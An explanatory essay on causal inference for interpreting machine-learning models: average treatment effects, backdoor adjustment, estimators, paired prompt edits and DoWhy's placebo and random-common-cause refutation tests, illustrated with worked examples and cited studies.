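# Average treatment effects and refutation tests as checks on which inputs drive a model's output

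## What it means for an input to drive a model's output

The average treatment effect is the mean outcome a group would have if every member received some treatment, minus the mean outcome if no member did. Medical researchers use it to judge drugs, and economists use it to judge job programmes. Researchers who study machine-learning models use it too, replacing the drug with a feature of the model's input and the patient's health with some measure of the output. They often compute the effect using a causal graph, which is a diagram of what causes what, and then run refutation tests, which repeat the calculation on altered data to check whether it gives an answer known in advance. They cite the estimate and the tests it passed to support the claim that the feature drives the output.

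Suppose that a language model that writes computer code predicts the next piece of a program less accurately when the program contains a bug. The bug may be causing the errors, but the program's length could also explain them. Buggy programs tend to be longer than correct ones, since more code leaves more room for mistakes, and a model may well do worse on long programs whether or not they contain bugs. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to motivate a causal method for studying code models. It lists three graphs that would all produce the correlation: bugs lower the accuracy, low accuracy brings about the bugs, or a third factor, such as the number of tokens, affects both. The correlation alone does not rule out any of them, but common sense rules out the second, because low accuracy cannot put a bug into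 a program that has already been written.

A developer who wants better output needs to know what lowers the model's accuracy. If bugs lower it, the developer should fix them before asking the model for help. If the file's length lowers it, fixing the bugs won't help, but splitting up the file might.

### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model makes the rival explanations precise. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the causal model omits. Three variables are enough for the buggy-code case: program length, Z; the treatment T, which is 1 if the program has a bug and 0 otherwise; and the outcome Y, the model's accuracy on that program.

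Z = f_Z(U_Z)

T = f_T(Z, U_T)

Y = f_Y(T, Z, U_Y)

The U terms are the noise. The corresponding graph has arrows from length to bugs, from length to accuracy and from bugs to accuracy. Length is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (bugs) and the outcome (accuracy), so it would make the two vary together even if bugs had no influence on accuracy.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, Judea Pearl (2009) points out that the assumptions in such a graph lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow asserts that there is no influence, while an arrow allows for one that may turn out to be zero. This graph, for example, has no variable for the programmer's skill. Skilled programmers probably write fewer bugs, and they may also write more conventional code that is easier to predict. Anyone who draws the graph with three variables and treats the noise terms as independent is assuming that no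 such omitted factor matters.

Pearl represents an intervention, written do(T = t), by replacing the equation for T with the constant t and leaving the other equations unchanged. After do(T = 1), every program has a bug, including the short ones that would normally have none. This assumes that the intervention doesn't alter the other equations, which can be false. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, mention a patient whose behaviour changes on receiving a treatment, which changes how the outcome depends on the treatment.

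The ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | T = 1) describes the model's accuracy on programs that happen to have bugs. P(Y | do(T = 1)) describes what its accuracy would be if somebody put a bug into every program. An invented example illustrates how much the two can differ. Of 1,000 programs, half are short and half are long. A fifth of the short ones and four fifths of the long ones have bugs. The model is right 80% of the time on short programs and 50% of the time on long ones, whether or not they have bugs.

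| | Short programs | Long programs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that happen to have a bug | 100 | 400 | 56% |
| Programs that happen to have none | 400 | 100 | 74% |
| All programs after do(T = 1) | 500 | 500 | 65% |
| All programs after do(T = 0) | 500 | 500 | 65% |

Someone who merely compares the programs as they come will find a gap of 18 percentage points and may well blame the bugs. The effect of the bugs is nil. In symbols, and provided that length is the only confounder:

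E(Y | T = 1) = Σ_z E(Y | T = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z | T = 1)

E(Y | do(T = 1)) = Σ_z E(Y | T = 1, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

E stands for the mean, and each sum runs over the possible lengths. The sums contain the same accuracies and differ only in their weights. The sum for seeing weights each length by how common it is among buggy programs, which are mostly long, while the sum for doing weights it by how common it is among all programs.

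With a million programs, the margin of error would be smaller, but the gap would still be 18 points. Nor could an analyst tell from the data alone that length was a confounder. Confounding bias, in Pearl's words, "cannot be detected or corrected by statistical methods alone", because a variable on the path from treatment to outcome can show the same correlations as a confounder. Suppose that programmers respond to bugs by adding clumsy workarounds. Then bugs make programs longer, the extra length is one of the ways bugs affect the outcome, and an analyst who holds length fixed removes part of the effect being measured. Deciding whether length is a confounder or part of the effect requires some knowledge of how people write programs.

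### Two outcomes for every case

Statisticians also have an older notation, which Wang and colleagues trace to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments in 1923. It gives each case i two potential outcomes: Y_i(1), the outcome if the case gets the treatment, and Y_i(0), the outcome if it does not. The effect on that case is the difference, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all cases. The two notations fit together. Y_i(1) is the value that the equations yield for case i after do(T = 1), with that case's noise terms kept as they were, so

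ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)].

We can never observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment, because a patient who took a drug on Monday cannot also have gone without it on Monday. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and most of their methods for estimating causal effects are ways of working around it. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. Without it, the groups may differ in ways that also affect the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, motivated and well-educated people are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not.

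An average can also hide effects on individual cases. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads or tails makes no difference, but calling tails on this flip would have won $10,000. Similarly, an edit that raises a model's score on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an ATE of zero, although it changes every output.

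### Found inputs and edited inputs

A researcher can measure a feature's effect on a model's output either by collecting inputs that already differ in the feature and comparing the outputs, or by editing the feature in one input and running the model again.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset that supports comparisons of both original and edited reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect (the food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. In the paper's toy example, the excellent lobster becomes terrible while the decor stays excellent and the waiter stays rude. With original reviews, one estimates the food's effect by subtracting the model's mean predicted rating for reviews that complain about the food from its mean for reviews that praise it. With edited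 reviews, one takes the difference in predicted rating within each pair of versions and averages those differences. If diners who like the food also tend to like the service, the estimate from original reviews will include some of the service's influence. Using edited pairs avoids this error as long as the crowdworkers left the service unchanged.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) show how wrong a comparison of found inputs can go in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained a network to tell pictures of horizontal bars from pictures of vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Then they flipped only the colour of each test bar. The network gave the same answers, so the ATE of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, gave colour the highest possible score,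 1.0. A simple comparison of found pictures would also have made colour seem to matter. With equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, a network that always gets the orientation right will answer "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and only 10% of the red ones.

Editing has this power because a researcher can run a model again on the same input with one thing altered, which no doctor can do with a patient. Both potential outcomes are there to be observed. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, make the point in a study at the Bank of England. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the demographic profile of a British survey respondent and asked how much prices had risen over the past year. They did this once with recent inflation figures in the prompt (17% for food and 88% for energy, among others) and once without. For respondent i with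 profile x_i, the individual effect is simply a subtraction, where g is the model's answer:

τ_i = g(t = 1; x_i) − g(t = 0; x_i)

On average, the inflation figures raised the model's answer from about 3.2% to about 10.8%, an ATE of 7.6 percentage points. The respondent's income or region cannot explain the gap, because both prompts use the same profile. The researchers still had to choose whether the "untreated" prompt should leave out the inflation figures or replace them with long-run averages, and the two baselines measure different effects.

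Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the temperature is zero and all the other noise in its causal model is held fixed, the difference between two outputs is exactly the individual effect. At higher temperatures, each output is one draw from a distribution, so the difference between a single pair of runs mixes the effect with random variation. Averaging over repeated runs can remove most of that variation.

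It is harder to edit an input so that only one concept changes. Goyal and colleagues describe a chain that runs from concepts (a car, a bicycle, the time of day) to an image, and from the image to the classifier's output. Researchers can run the classifier at will, but they have much less control over how a concept affects the image. To find the effect of maleness on a classifier that recognises doctors, they would have to replace each male doctor in the pictures with a woman in the same clothes and pose. If the clothes change too, the measured effect is partly due to the clothes. Text has the same problem. A programmer who repairs a bug adds, deletes or rewrites code, so the repaired program differs from the buggy one in more than its correctness.

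When one feature of an input is edited, it isn't obvious what else should stay the same. The crowdworkers who rewrote the restaurant reviews were told to hold every other aspect constant. Toker and colleagues instead write out a structural causal model for documents such as CVs, with a language model as the last step that turns the concepts into text. To make an edited version, they change the value of one concept, recompute everything that depends on it and have the language model write the document again. If the causal graph has an arrow from education to work experience, for example, changing a candidate's education also changes their experience, and the measured effect includes both changes. This effect and the one measured with everything else held constant are both legitimate, but they can differ a lot in size, and readers can't tell which one a report gives if it says only "the effect".

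Researchers still work with found inputs partly because some experiments are impractical. Palacio and colleagues give the examples of making developers strip the comments out of a training corpus and training hundreds of models just to try different treatments. A study can also combine the two designs. In their data, each buggy program has a repaired counterpart, as in an editing study, but they estimate the effect with methods made for found data and treat length as a confounder.

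### The usual procedure

Those methods follow four steps. The researcher first draws the causal graph, then identifies the effect by showing that the available data are enough to compute it under the graph's assumptions. This second step often uses the backdoor criterion, a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. The researcher then estimates the effect and, finally, tries to refute the estimate. Of the two most common refutation tests, one replaces the treatment with a random placebo and the other adds a random covariate.

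DoWhy, a free Python library, made this sequence standard. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) explain in *DoWhy* that most earlier libraries handled only one of the steps and none made it easy to run several refutations. By then DoWhy had more than 300,000 downloads. It inspired the four-step pipeline of Palacio and colleagues, who also used it to look for ways to identify their effects.

Researchers can check a predictive model against held-out data, but they cannot check a causal estimate this way because observational data do not contain the true effect. Refutation tests partly make up for this. Sharma and colleagues write that causal assumptions "cannot be fully verified", and that the tests check only some of the conditions that would have to hold if the assumptions were true. An estimate that fails a test has something wrong with it, but it is much less clear what passing shows.

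What it means for an input to drive a model's output depends in part on what the researcher wants to claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match claims about language models to the evidence each requires. If researchers alter a model's internal activations and it then refuses requests more often, they can claim that intervening at that point changes refusals under the conditions they tested. They can't yet claim to have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts. Similarly, "the model does worse because the code is buggy" is a stronger claim than "accuracy fell when we put bugs into these programs". The question is how far, if at all, passing a refutation test justifies moving from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

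## Identifying and estimating the average effect

Before running a refutation test, a researcher has to identify and estimate the effect. With observational data, identification usually means choosing the right variables to hold fixed.

### Which variables to hold fixed

Imagine a model that scores letters of complaint by how soon a company should answer them. It gives long letters 0.7 and short letters 0.2, and politeness makes no difference. With Z = 1 for a long letter and Z = 0 for a short one, the score is

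Y = 0.2 + 0.5 · Z

Half of the letters are long. A long letter leaves more room for courtesies, so 80% of the long letters are polite but only 20% of the short ones are. Out of 100 letters, 50 are polite (40 long and 10 short) and 50 are impolite (10 long and 40 short). The polite letters average 0.60 and the impolite ones 0.30, so an analyst who only compares these averages will attribute the 0.30-point difference to politeness.

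Judea Pearl's backdoor criterion is a rule for choosing what to hold fixed in such a comparison. A path is any series of arrows that connects the treatment to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as politeness ← length → score. A set of variables meets the criterion if it contains no effects of the treatment and blocks every backdoor path. If Z meets it, the adjustment formula gives the average treatment effect:

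ATE = Σ_z [E(Y | T = 1, Z = z) − E(Y | T = 0, Z = z)] · P(Z = z)

For the letters, the formula gives (0.7 − 0.7) · 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.2) · 0.5 = 0. The data must include both polite and impolite letters of each length (the overlap requirement), or one of the means inside the brackets is undefined.

Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths that run through it, but at a collider, where two arrows meet (A → M ← B), it opens a path that was blocked. Zhao and Hastie (2019) illustrate this with a small graph in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose that older customers write longer and politer letters, that serious complaints make for longer letters, and that the model also gives serious complaints higher scores. Holding length fixed blocks politeness ← length → score, as before, but it opens politeness ← age → length ← seriousness → score. If a young customer has written a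 long letter, the complaint is probably serious, since age doesn't explain the length. Young customers are also less polite, so among long letters rudeness will be associated with high scores. The analyst therefore has to hold age or seriousness fixed as well.

Adjusting for every measured variable is therefore unsafe. Adjusting for some variables opens a path that was closed, and others, such as the extra length that a bug's workarounds add to a program, are part of the effect.

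When nobody has measured the confounders, an instrumental variable can sometimes identify the effect without them. This is a variable W that changes the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only by way of the treatment. The last condition is the exclusion assumption. If W is either 0 or 1 and the treatment has the same effect on every case, then

effect = [E(Y | W = 1) − E(Y | W = 0)] / [E(T | W = 1) − E(T | W = 0)]

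The instrumental variable estimate divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If the treatment's effect differs between cases, the estimate applies only to cases whose treatment the instrument changed, and only if the instrument never makes any case less likely to receive the treatment.

Suppose that the company's web form shows a random half of its customers a reminder to be polite, which raises the share of polite letters from 50% to 70%. If the reminder does nothing else, the mean score stays at 0.45 and the ratio is 0, which is correct because the model ignores politeness. But the reminder might also lead some customers to reread their letter and add details. If the share of long letters rises from 50% to 60%, the mean score rises to 0.50 and the ratio becomes 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Showing the reminder at random guarantees that it shares no causes with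 the score, but it doesn't guarantee exclusion, which no calculation on these data could confirm. A researcher who edits a prompt faces much the same problem if the edit alters anything besides the feature of interest.

### What changes when the experimenter edits the input

Now suppose that an experimenter writes a polite and an impolite version of each of the 100 letters, keeping the length the same. Both groups contain 50 long letters and 50 short ones, both average 0.45, and the raw difference is 0. Because the experimenter decides which letters are polite, there is no longer an arrow into politeness from length or any other variable. That leaves no backdoor path to block, so the design identifies the effect of the edit even if there are confounders nobody has thought of.

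However, it is the effect of the edit. Calling it the effect of politeness requires the consistency assumption, and *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that many text edits violate that assumption.

Adjustment is still useful in experiments, but less so. If the experimenter makes only one version of each letter, choosing 50 at random to be polite, one group may get more long letters by chance. The standard error of the difference is then 0.05, all of it due to length, and adjusting for length removes it. This imbalance can't arise if the experimenter makes both versions of every letter.

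Adjusting for a variable that the edit itself changes will alter the estimated effect. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, studied whether polite prompts lead to shorter answers, which would lower the bills of firms that pay by the token. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rewrite real prompts in the opposite tone, kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens, and ran both versions. The answers averaged 483.4 tokens for the polite versions and 495.7 for the others, a difference of 12.4. Their main result is a larger difference, 14.4, because their regression also holds prompt length fixed to "mitigate length based confounding". But length cannot be a confounder when every prompt appears in both tones. Politeness adds about two tokens to a prompt, and each extra prompt token goes with about one extra answer token, so holding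 length fixed leaves out the roughly two tokens that the added words contribute to the answer. A firm that wants to know how its customers' politeness affects its bill should use 12.4, which includes the effect of those added words.

Editing also fails to identify the effect if the choice of edit depends on the input. Prompt optimizers, which are programs that improve a prompt by trying out changes, choose those changes based on the prompt's current state. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) therefore treats their edits as observational data and adjusts for factors including the prompt's length, number of worked examples and room for improvement. The optimizers also often change several features at once, so the paper describes its results as adjusted associations and does not claim to identify causal effects.

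Comparing inputs as they were found can give a very different estimate from comparing edited versions of the same input. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, which should hardly depend on the review's length. It resamples the reviews to strengthen the correlation between being long and being positive. As the correlation grew, so did the difference in mean score between long and short reviews, while the difference between rewritten versions of the same review stayed near zero. For reward models, which score answers during the training of a language model, the difference in means also gave much larger effects of length than the rewrites did. Some of the bias towards long answers that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from the data used to measure it.

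### Inputs and the features they record

A partial dependence plot is a standard chart for showing how a model's output varies with one of its inputs. To find its height at the value x, one sets that input to x in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model g on all the rows and averages:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ_i g(x, z_i)

Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the adjustment formula, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. Whether the plot shows causal effects depends on which effects one means.

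In one example Zhao and Hastie cite, an algorithm trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. This was because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" will make such a model predict a lower risk of death. This is a real effect on the model's output, even though asthma itself doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

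In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) build this distinction into the graph by giving each feature two variables, one for its true value and one for the value that goes into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal. An intervention on the input cuts the link between them, so the record can list asthma for a patient who doesn't have it. The true values may cause one another in any way, but they affect the output only through the inputs. Computing an input's effect therefore requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that inputs cause outputs, and the average in the partial dependence plot is exactly E(Y | do(X = x)).

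On these grounds, they argue that an analyst should set the input of interest in every row, and not just pick out the rows that already have the value in question. Take a model with two inputs that simply returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose that in the data both inputs are always equal, each being 1 half of the time. The mean output is 1 among the rows where x₂ = 1 and 0 among the rows where x₂ = 0, so an analyst who averages within those rows will think that the second input matters. Setting x₂ to 1 in every row and then to 0 in every row gives a mean of 1/2 both times. The choice also affects Shapley values, a popular method of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. If one computes them from the averages within rows, the useless input gets a credit of plus or minus 1/4, and if one computes them by setting inputs, it gets none. (Setting x₂ alone does mean running the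 model on pairs that never occur in the data.)

To read a partial dependence plot as showing a causal effect in the world, Zhao and Hastie say you need a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to be sure that the backdoor criterion holds, and suitable charts. One of their examples is house prices in 506 areas around Boston. The predicted price barely changes with air pollution until pollution reaches a certain level, and then the price drops sharply. Even assuming that pollution doesn't affect the other variables, such as crime and the age of the houses, they decline to say whether the drop is causal or due to a confounder missing from the data.

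The effect of distance from the city's employment centres is harder to estimate, because distance probably affects many of the other variables. Houses far from the centres cost more on the whole, but with everything else held fixed, a house very close to them is worth more. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows the direct effect of a treatment, with all other variables kept at their original values, and omits any effect the treatment has by changing them.

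Unlike the inputs in these examples, politeness describes many tokens together, as do length and tone. A language model's inputs are the individual tokens, and Janzing and colleagues' guarantee covers only those. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* notes that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails for higher-level features. It fails for the letters because the words that make a letter polite come along with other words, and the model reads all of them.

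### When an edit would mean retraining

Some causes of a model's output lie in its training data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether models state facts by following simple word counts. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___". Such a model might pick the place that appears most often alongside Obama in its training text and ignore the word "born". Testing this directly would mean altering the counts, retraining the model and checking whether its answer changes. This is highly impractical for large models and corpora, so the researchers used the existing counts in Wikipedia and a collection of books.

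They drew a causal graph of how facts, sentences, counts and predictions affect one another, and derived an adjustment formula for each of three possible shortcuts. The model might be repeating a sentence it had seen word for word, choosing the word that most often completes that sentence pattern whatever the subject, or choosing the word that most often appears with the subject whatever the pattern. For the last shortcut, they adjusted for how often the two words occur together, grouping the counts into five bins. They also used matching, which pairs each treated case with a similar untreated one. For example, Apple is the company that appears most often with the Safari browser (269 times), so they matched that pair with the runner-up, Safari and Google (256 times).

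In the base version of BERT, a word's chance of being the model's answer rose by 18.5 percentage points if it was the word that appeared most often with the subject. The effect was 12.4 points for being the most frequent completion of the pattern and 3.0 points for the model having seen the exact sentence. As a check, the study repeated the analysis on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. The estimates for the word that appeared most often with the subject were all within half a point of zero, but those for completions of the pattern reached 3.6 points in magnitude. The 3.1-point pattern effect reported for ALBERT-base, one of the trained models, may therefore not be real.

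An obvious confounder is whether the answer is factually correct. France appears with Paris so often because Paris is its capital, and a model that had learned this fact would answer "France" without relying on how often the two words appear together. To address this, Elazar and colleagues added sentences for which the usual answer is wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". A hypothetical model that always gave the correct answer would then show an effect of only 0.2 points, so factual knowledge alone can't account for 18.5. But a model that had learned the capitals and failed to account for the word "not" would also answer "France", and its results would look like those of a model that relies on counts. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method rests on an untestable assumption of no unobserved confounders, and that they left sensitivity analysis to later work. The estimates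 are good evidence that counts affect these models' answers, but weaker evidence of the size of that effect.

### The estimators

An estimator is a formula that turns a finite dataset into a number. In what follows, case i has treatment T_i (1 or 0), outcome Y_i and covariates Z_i. There are n cases, of which n₁ are treated and n₀ are not. The simplest estimator is the difference in means:

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_{T_i = 1} Y_i − (1/n₀) Σ_{T_i = 0} Y_i

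It is right for randomly assigned edits and gives the misleading 0.30 for the letters as found. When the researcher has run both versions of every input, the natural estimator is the paired difference,

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

which equals the difference in means over the same runs but, as a rule, has a smaller standard error.

The remaining estimators are for found data, and each carries out the adjustment in its own way. Stratification follows the adjustment formula literally. One sorts the cases into groups with the same covariates, takes the difference in means within each group, and weights the differences by the size of the groups:

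τ̂ = Σ_z (n_z / n) · (mean of treated cases in group z − mean of untreated cases in group z)

This works well for letters that are either long or short. With ten yes/no covariates, there are 1,024 groups, and many will have no treated cases or no untreated ones. Regression copes by assuming a shape for the relationship. In its commonest form, one fits

Y_i = β₀ + β_T · T_i + β_Z · Z_i + error

and reads the effect off as β_T, which is 0 for the letters and would be 0.30 if the analyst left length out. This equation assumes that the treatment has the same effect on every case. To drop that assumption, one fits the outcome separately for treated cases, μ̂₁(Z), and untreated cases, μ̂₀(Z), predicts both outcomes for everyone and averages the difference μ̂₁(Z_i) − μ̂₀(Z_i).

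Another approach models the treatment in place of the outcome. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates, e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z). It is 0.8 for long letters and 0.2 for short ones. Propensity matching compares each treated case with m(i), the untreated case whose score is closest:

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_{T_i = 1} [Y_i − Y_{m(i)}]

Because the sum includes only treated cases, this estimates the effect on the treated. Estimating the ATE also requires finding a match for each untreated case.

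Weighting keeps all the cases and counts the unusual ones more heavily:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [T_i · Y_i / e(Z_i) − (1 − T_i) · Y_i / (1 − e(Z_i))]

Each of the 40 long polite letters gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 10 short polite letters gets 1/0.2 = 5. They then count as 50 long letters and 50 short ones, with a mean of 0.45. Weighting the impolite letters the same way also gives a mean of 0.45, so the difference is 0. The weights become very large when a score is close to 0 or 1. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has a dataset for which regression gives −0.02 and this formula gives −1.52. Limiting the scores to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the formula's estimate to −0.71, which is still far from the regression estimate.

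Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. It starts from the regression estimate and uses weighting to correct the regression's errors:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [μ̂₁(Z_i) − μ̂₀(Z_i) + T_i · (Y_i − μ̂₁(Z_i)) / ê(Z_i) − (1 − T_i) · (Y_i − μ̂₀(Z_i)) / (1 − ê(Z_i))]

Given large samples, it is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. The reason is that its bias, for the treated mean, is the average of a product:

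bias = E[ (e(Z) − ê(Z)) / ê(Z) · (μ₁(Z) − μ̂₁(Z)) ]

The product is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, and otherwise the errors multiply. Ding simulated 500 datasets of 500 cases each and found the following average errors.

| Which model is wrong | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Propensity | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.01 |
| Outcome | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
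| Both | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The doubly robust estimator does worst in the last row, and Ding calls it "doubly fragile". Economists and statisticians have recently revived the method as double machine learning, which replaces the two simple models with flexible learning algorithms.

For a covariate with only a few values, such as long or short, stratification, weighting, doubly robust estimation and regression with a separate mean for each group all give the same estimate. The choice of method matters when there are many covariates or continuous ones, but none of these methods corrects for a missing confounder. If nobody had recorded the length of the letters, they would all give 0.30, including the doubly robust method, even with both of its models correct for the recorded variables.

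### Random answers and paired prompts

The standard error of a paired difference comes from the differences themselves. With d_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) and d̄ as their mean,

SE = √[ Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of each prompt. It is related to the separate standard errors of the two versions by

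SE_paired = √(SE₁² + SE₀² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₀)

where r is the correlation between the two outputs. Prompts that get a long answer in one version generally get a long one in the other, so r is usually positive and pairing narrows the margin of error at no cost. In the politeness study, Alavi and colleagues report a standard error of 3.26 tokens. The unpaired formula gives 3.28 with their figures, so they seem to have made no use of the pairing. If the two answers to a prompt had a correlation of 0.75, the paired standard error would be half as large.

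A model that picks its words at random adds noise of its own. The usual remedy is to run each version K times and average. Let δ_i be the true effect on prompt i, and let σ₁² and σ₀² be the variances of single answers to the two versions, averaged over the prompts. Then

SE² = [ Var(δ) + (σ₁² + σ₀²) / K ] / n

Raising K shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. The first term reflects how much the effect differs from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts will reduce its contribution. (It drops out if the claim concerns just these prompts and no others.)

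How much repetition helps depends on which term is larger. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured both terms for many pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers is usually the larger at ordinary temperatures. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different if each answers each problem once and the pairing is ignored. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. One model's answers to two versions of a prompt are probably more alike than two models' answers to the same prompt, so the gain may well be greater for prompt edits.

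An analyst who treats the K answers to one prompt as K independent prompts will report too small a standard error. The same happens with prompts that share a template or a passage of text. Miller's correction for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), a regression with a random intercept for each cluster makes the same correction if all the questions in a cluster are equally correlated.

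Setting the temperature to zero would also remove the random variation, but it changes what is being measured, so Miller advises against it unless the goal is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across them. Its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question where that chance exceeds 1/2, and its score rises to 3/4. Similarly, an edit that raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.9 has an effect of 0.3 at the normal setting and none at temperature zero.

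### What the average hides

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, and an edit to the prompt turns 8 answers from no to yes and 7 from yes to no. The edit changed 15% of the answers, but its ATE is (8 − 7) / 100 = 0.01. The paired standard error is 0.039, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.09, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the edit does nothing.

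With edited pairs, the remedy is easy, since both outcomes are there to compare. The researcher can report the share of answers that changed,

(1/n) Σ_i |Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)| = 0.15

next to the ATE. But this number has a weakness that the ATE lacks. Random changes cancel in an average, and they don't cancel here. If a model says yes to every question with probability 0.92, two runs of the very same prompt will disagree on 2 · 0.92 · 0.08, or about 15%, of the answers. The researcher has to run the unedited prompt twice and see how many answers change anyway.

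Charts can also show effects that an average hides. One can draw a curve for each row of the data instead of the single curve of a partial dependence plot. Zhao and Hastie draw these curves for a model that predicts the fuel economy of 398 cars. On average, acceleration makes little difference to the prediction, but over part of its range some cars' curves go up while others go down.

Observational data contain only one outcome per case, so we cannot count the answers that a treatment changed. We can, however, estimate the average effect separately for different kinds of cases. Elazar and colleagues did this with 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. Having seen the exact sentence in training raised the chance of the matching answer by 3.7 percentage points overall, but by 42 points for questions about religion. The word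 that appears most often with the subject had an effect of 58 points on questions about capitals, but only 2 points on questions about birthplaces.

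## The placebo and random-common-cause tests

An analyst who leaves out the length of the letters will get a false effect of 0.30 from every estimator, and nothing in the output will look wrong. Refutation tests are meant to expose mistakes. *Refuting Effect Estimates*, a guide from PyWhy, the open-source group that maintains DoWhy, divides the changes these tests make to the data into nullifying and invariant transformations. The placebo treatment test uses a nullifying transformation, which makes the true effect zero, so the estimate should be close to zero. The random common cause test uses an invariant transformation, which should leave the estimate unchanged.

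### How the tests run

The placebo treatment test has five steps:

1. Estimate the effect, τ̂, from the real data.
2. Replace the treatment column with a placebo, which is either a column of random values or the real treatment values shuffled among the rows. Leave the outcome and the covariates alone.
3. Run the same estimator on the altered data, with the same adjustment set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new placebo each time.
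5. Compare the placebo effects with zero.

The random common cause test leaves the treatment alone and adds a column:

1. Estimate the effect, τ̂, from the real data.
2. Draw a column of random numbers, W, that has nothing to do with any other column.
3. Add W to the adjustment set and run the estimator again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new W each time.
5. Compare the new estimates with τ̂.

DoWhy does 100 reruns unless the user chooses another number, according to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, the reference manual for the tests. It then reports the average of the new estimates and a p-value, which comes from counting how many reruns fall on each side of a reference value r:

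p = 2 · min(share of reruns above r, share of reruns below r)

The value of r is zero for the placebo test and τ̂ for the random common cause test. A p-value below 0.05 is a failure, so the desired result is a high p-value rather than the usual low one.

Two other tests follow the same pattern. The data subset test reruns the estimate on a random 80% of the rows, which shouldn't change it much. The dummy outcome test replaces the outcome and keeps the real treatment. By default the dummy outcome is pure noise, but the user can instead have the library predict the outcome from the covariates and use that prediction. The prediction depends on the covariates much as the real outcome does, but the treatment has no effect on it.

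PyWhy's *Applying refutation tests to the Lalonde and IHDP datasets* is the library's own worked example. The IHDP data describe infants in a health and development programme, with 25 covariates such as birth weight and the mother's education. Researchers simulated the outcomes in this file, so they know that the true effect is about 4. Propensity score weighting gives an estimate of 4.029, which passes three tests:

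| Test | Effect after the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random common cause | 4.030 | 0.92 |
| Placebo treatment (shuffled) | −0.025 | 0.90 |
| 80% subset | 4.021 | 0.96 |

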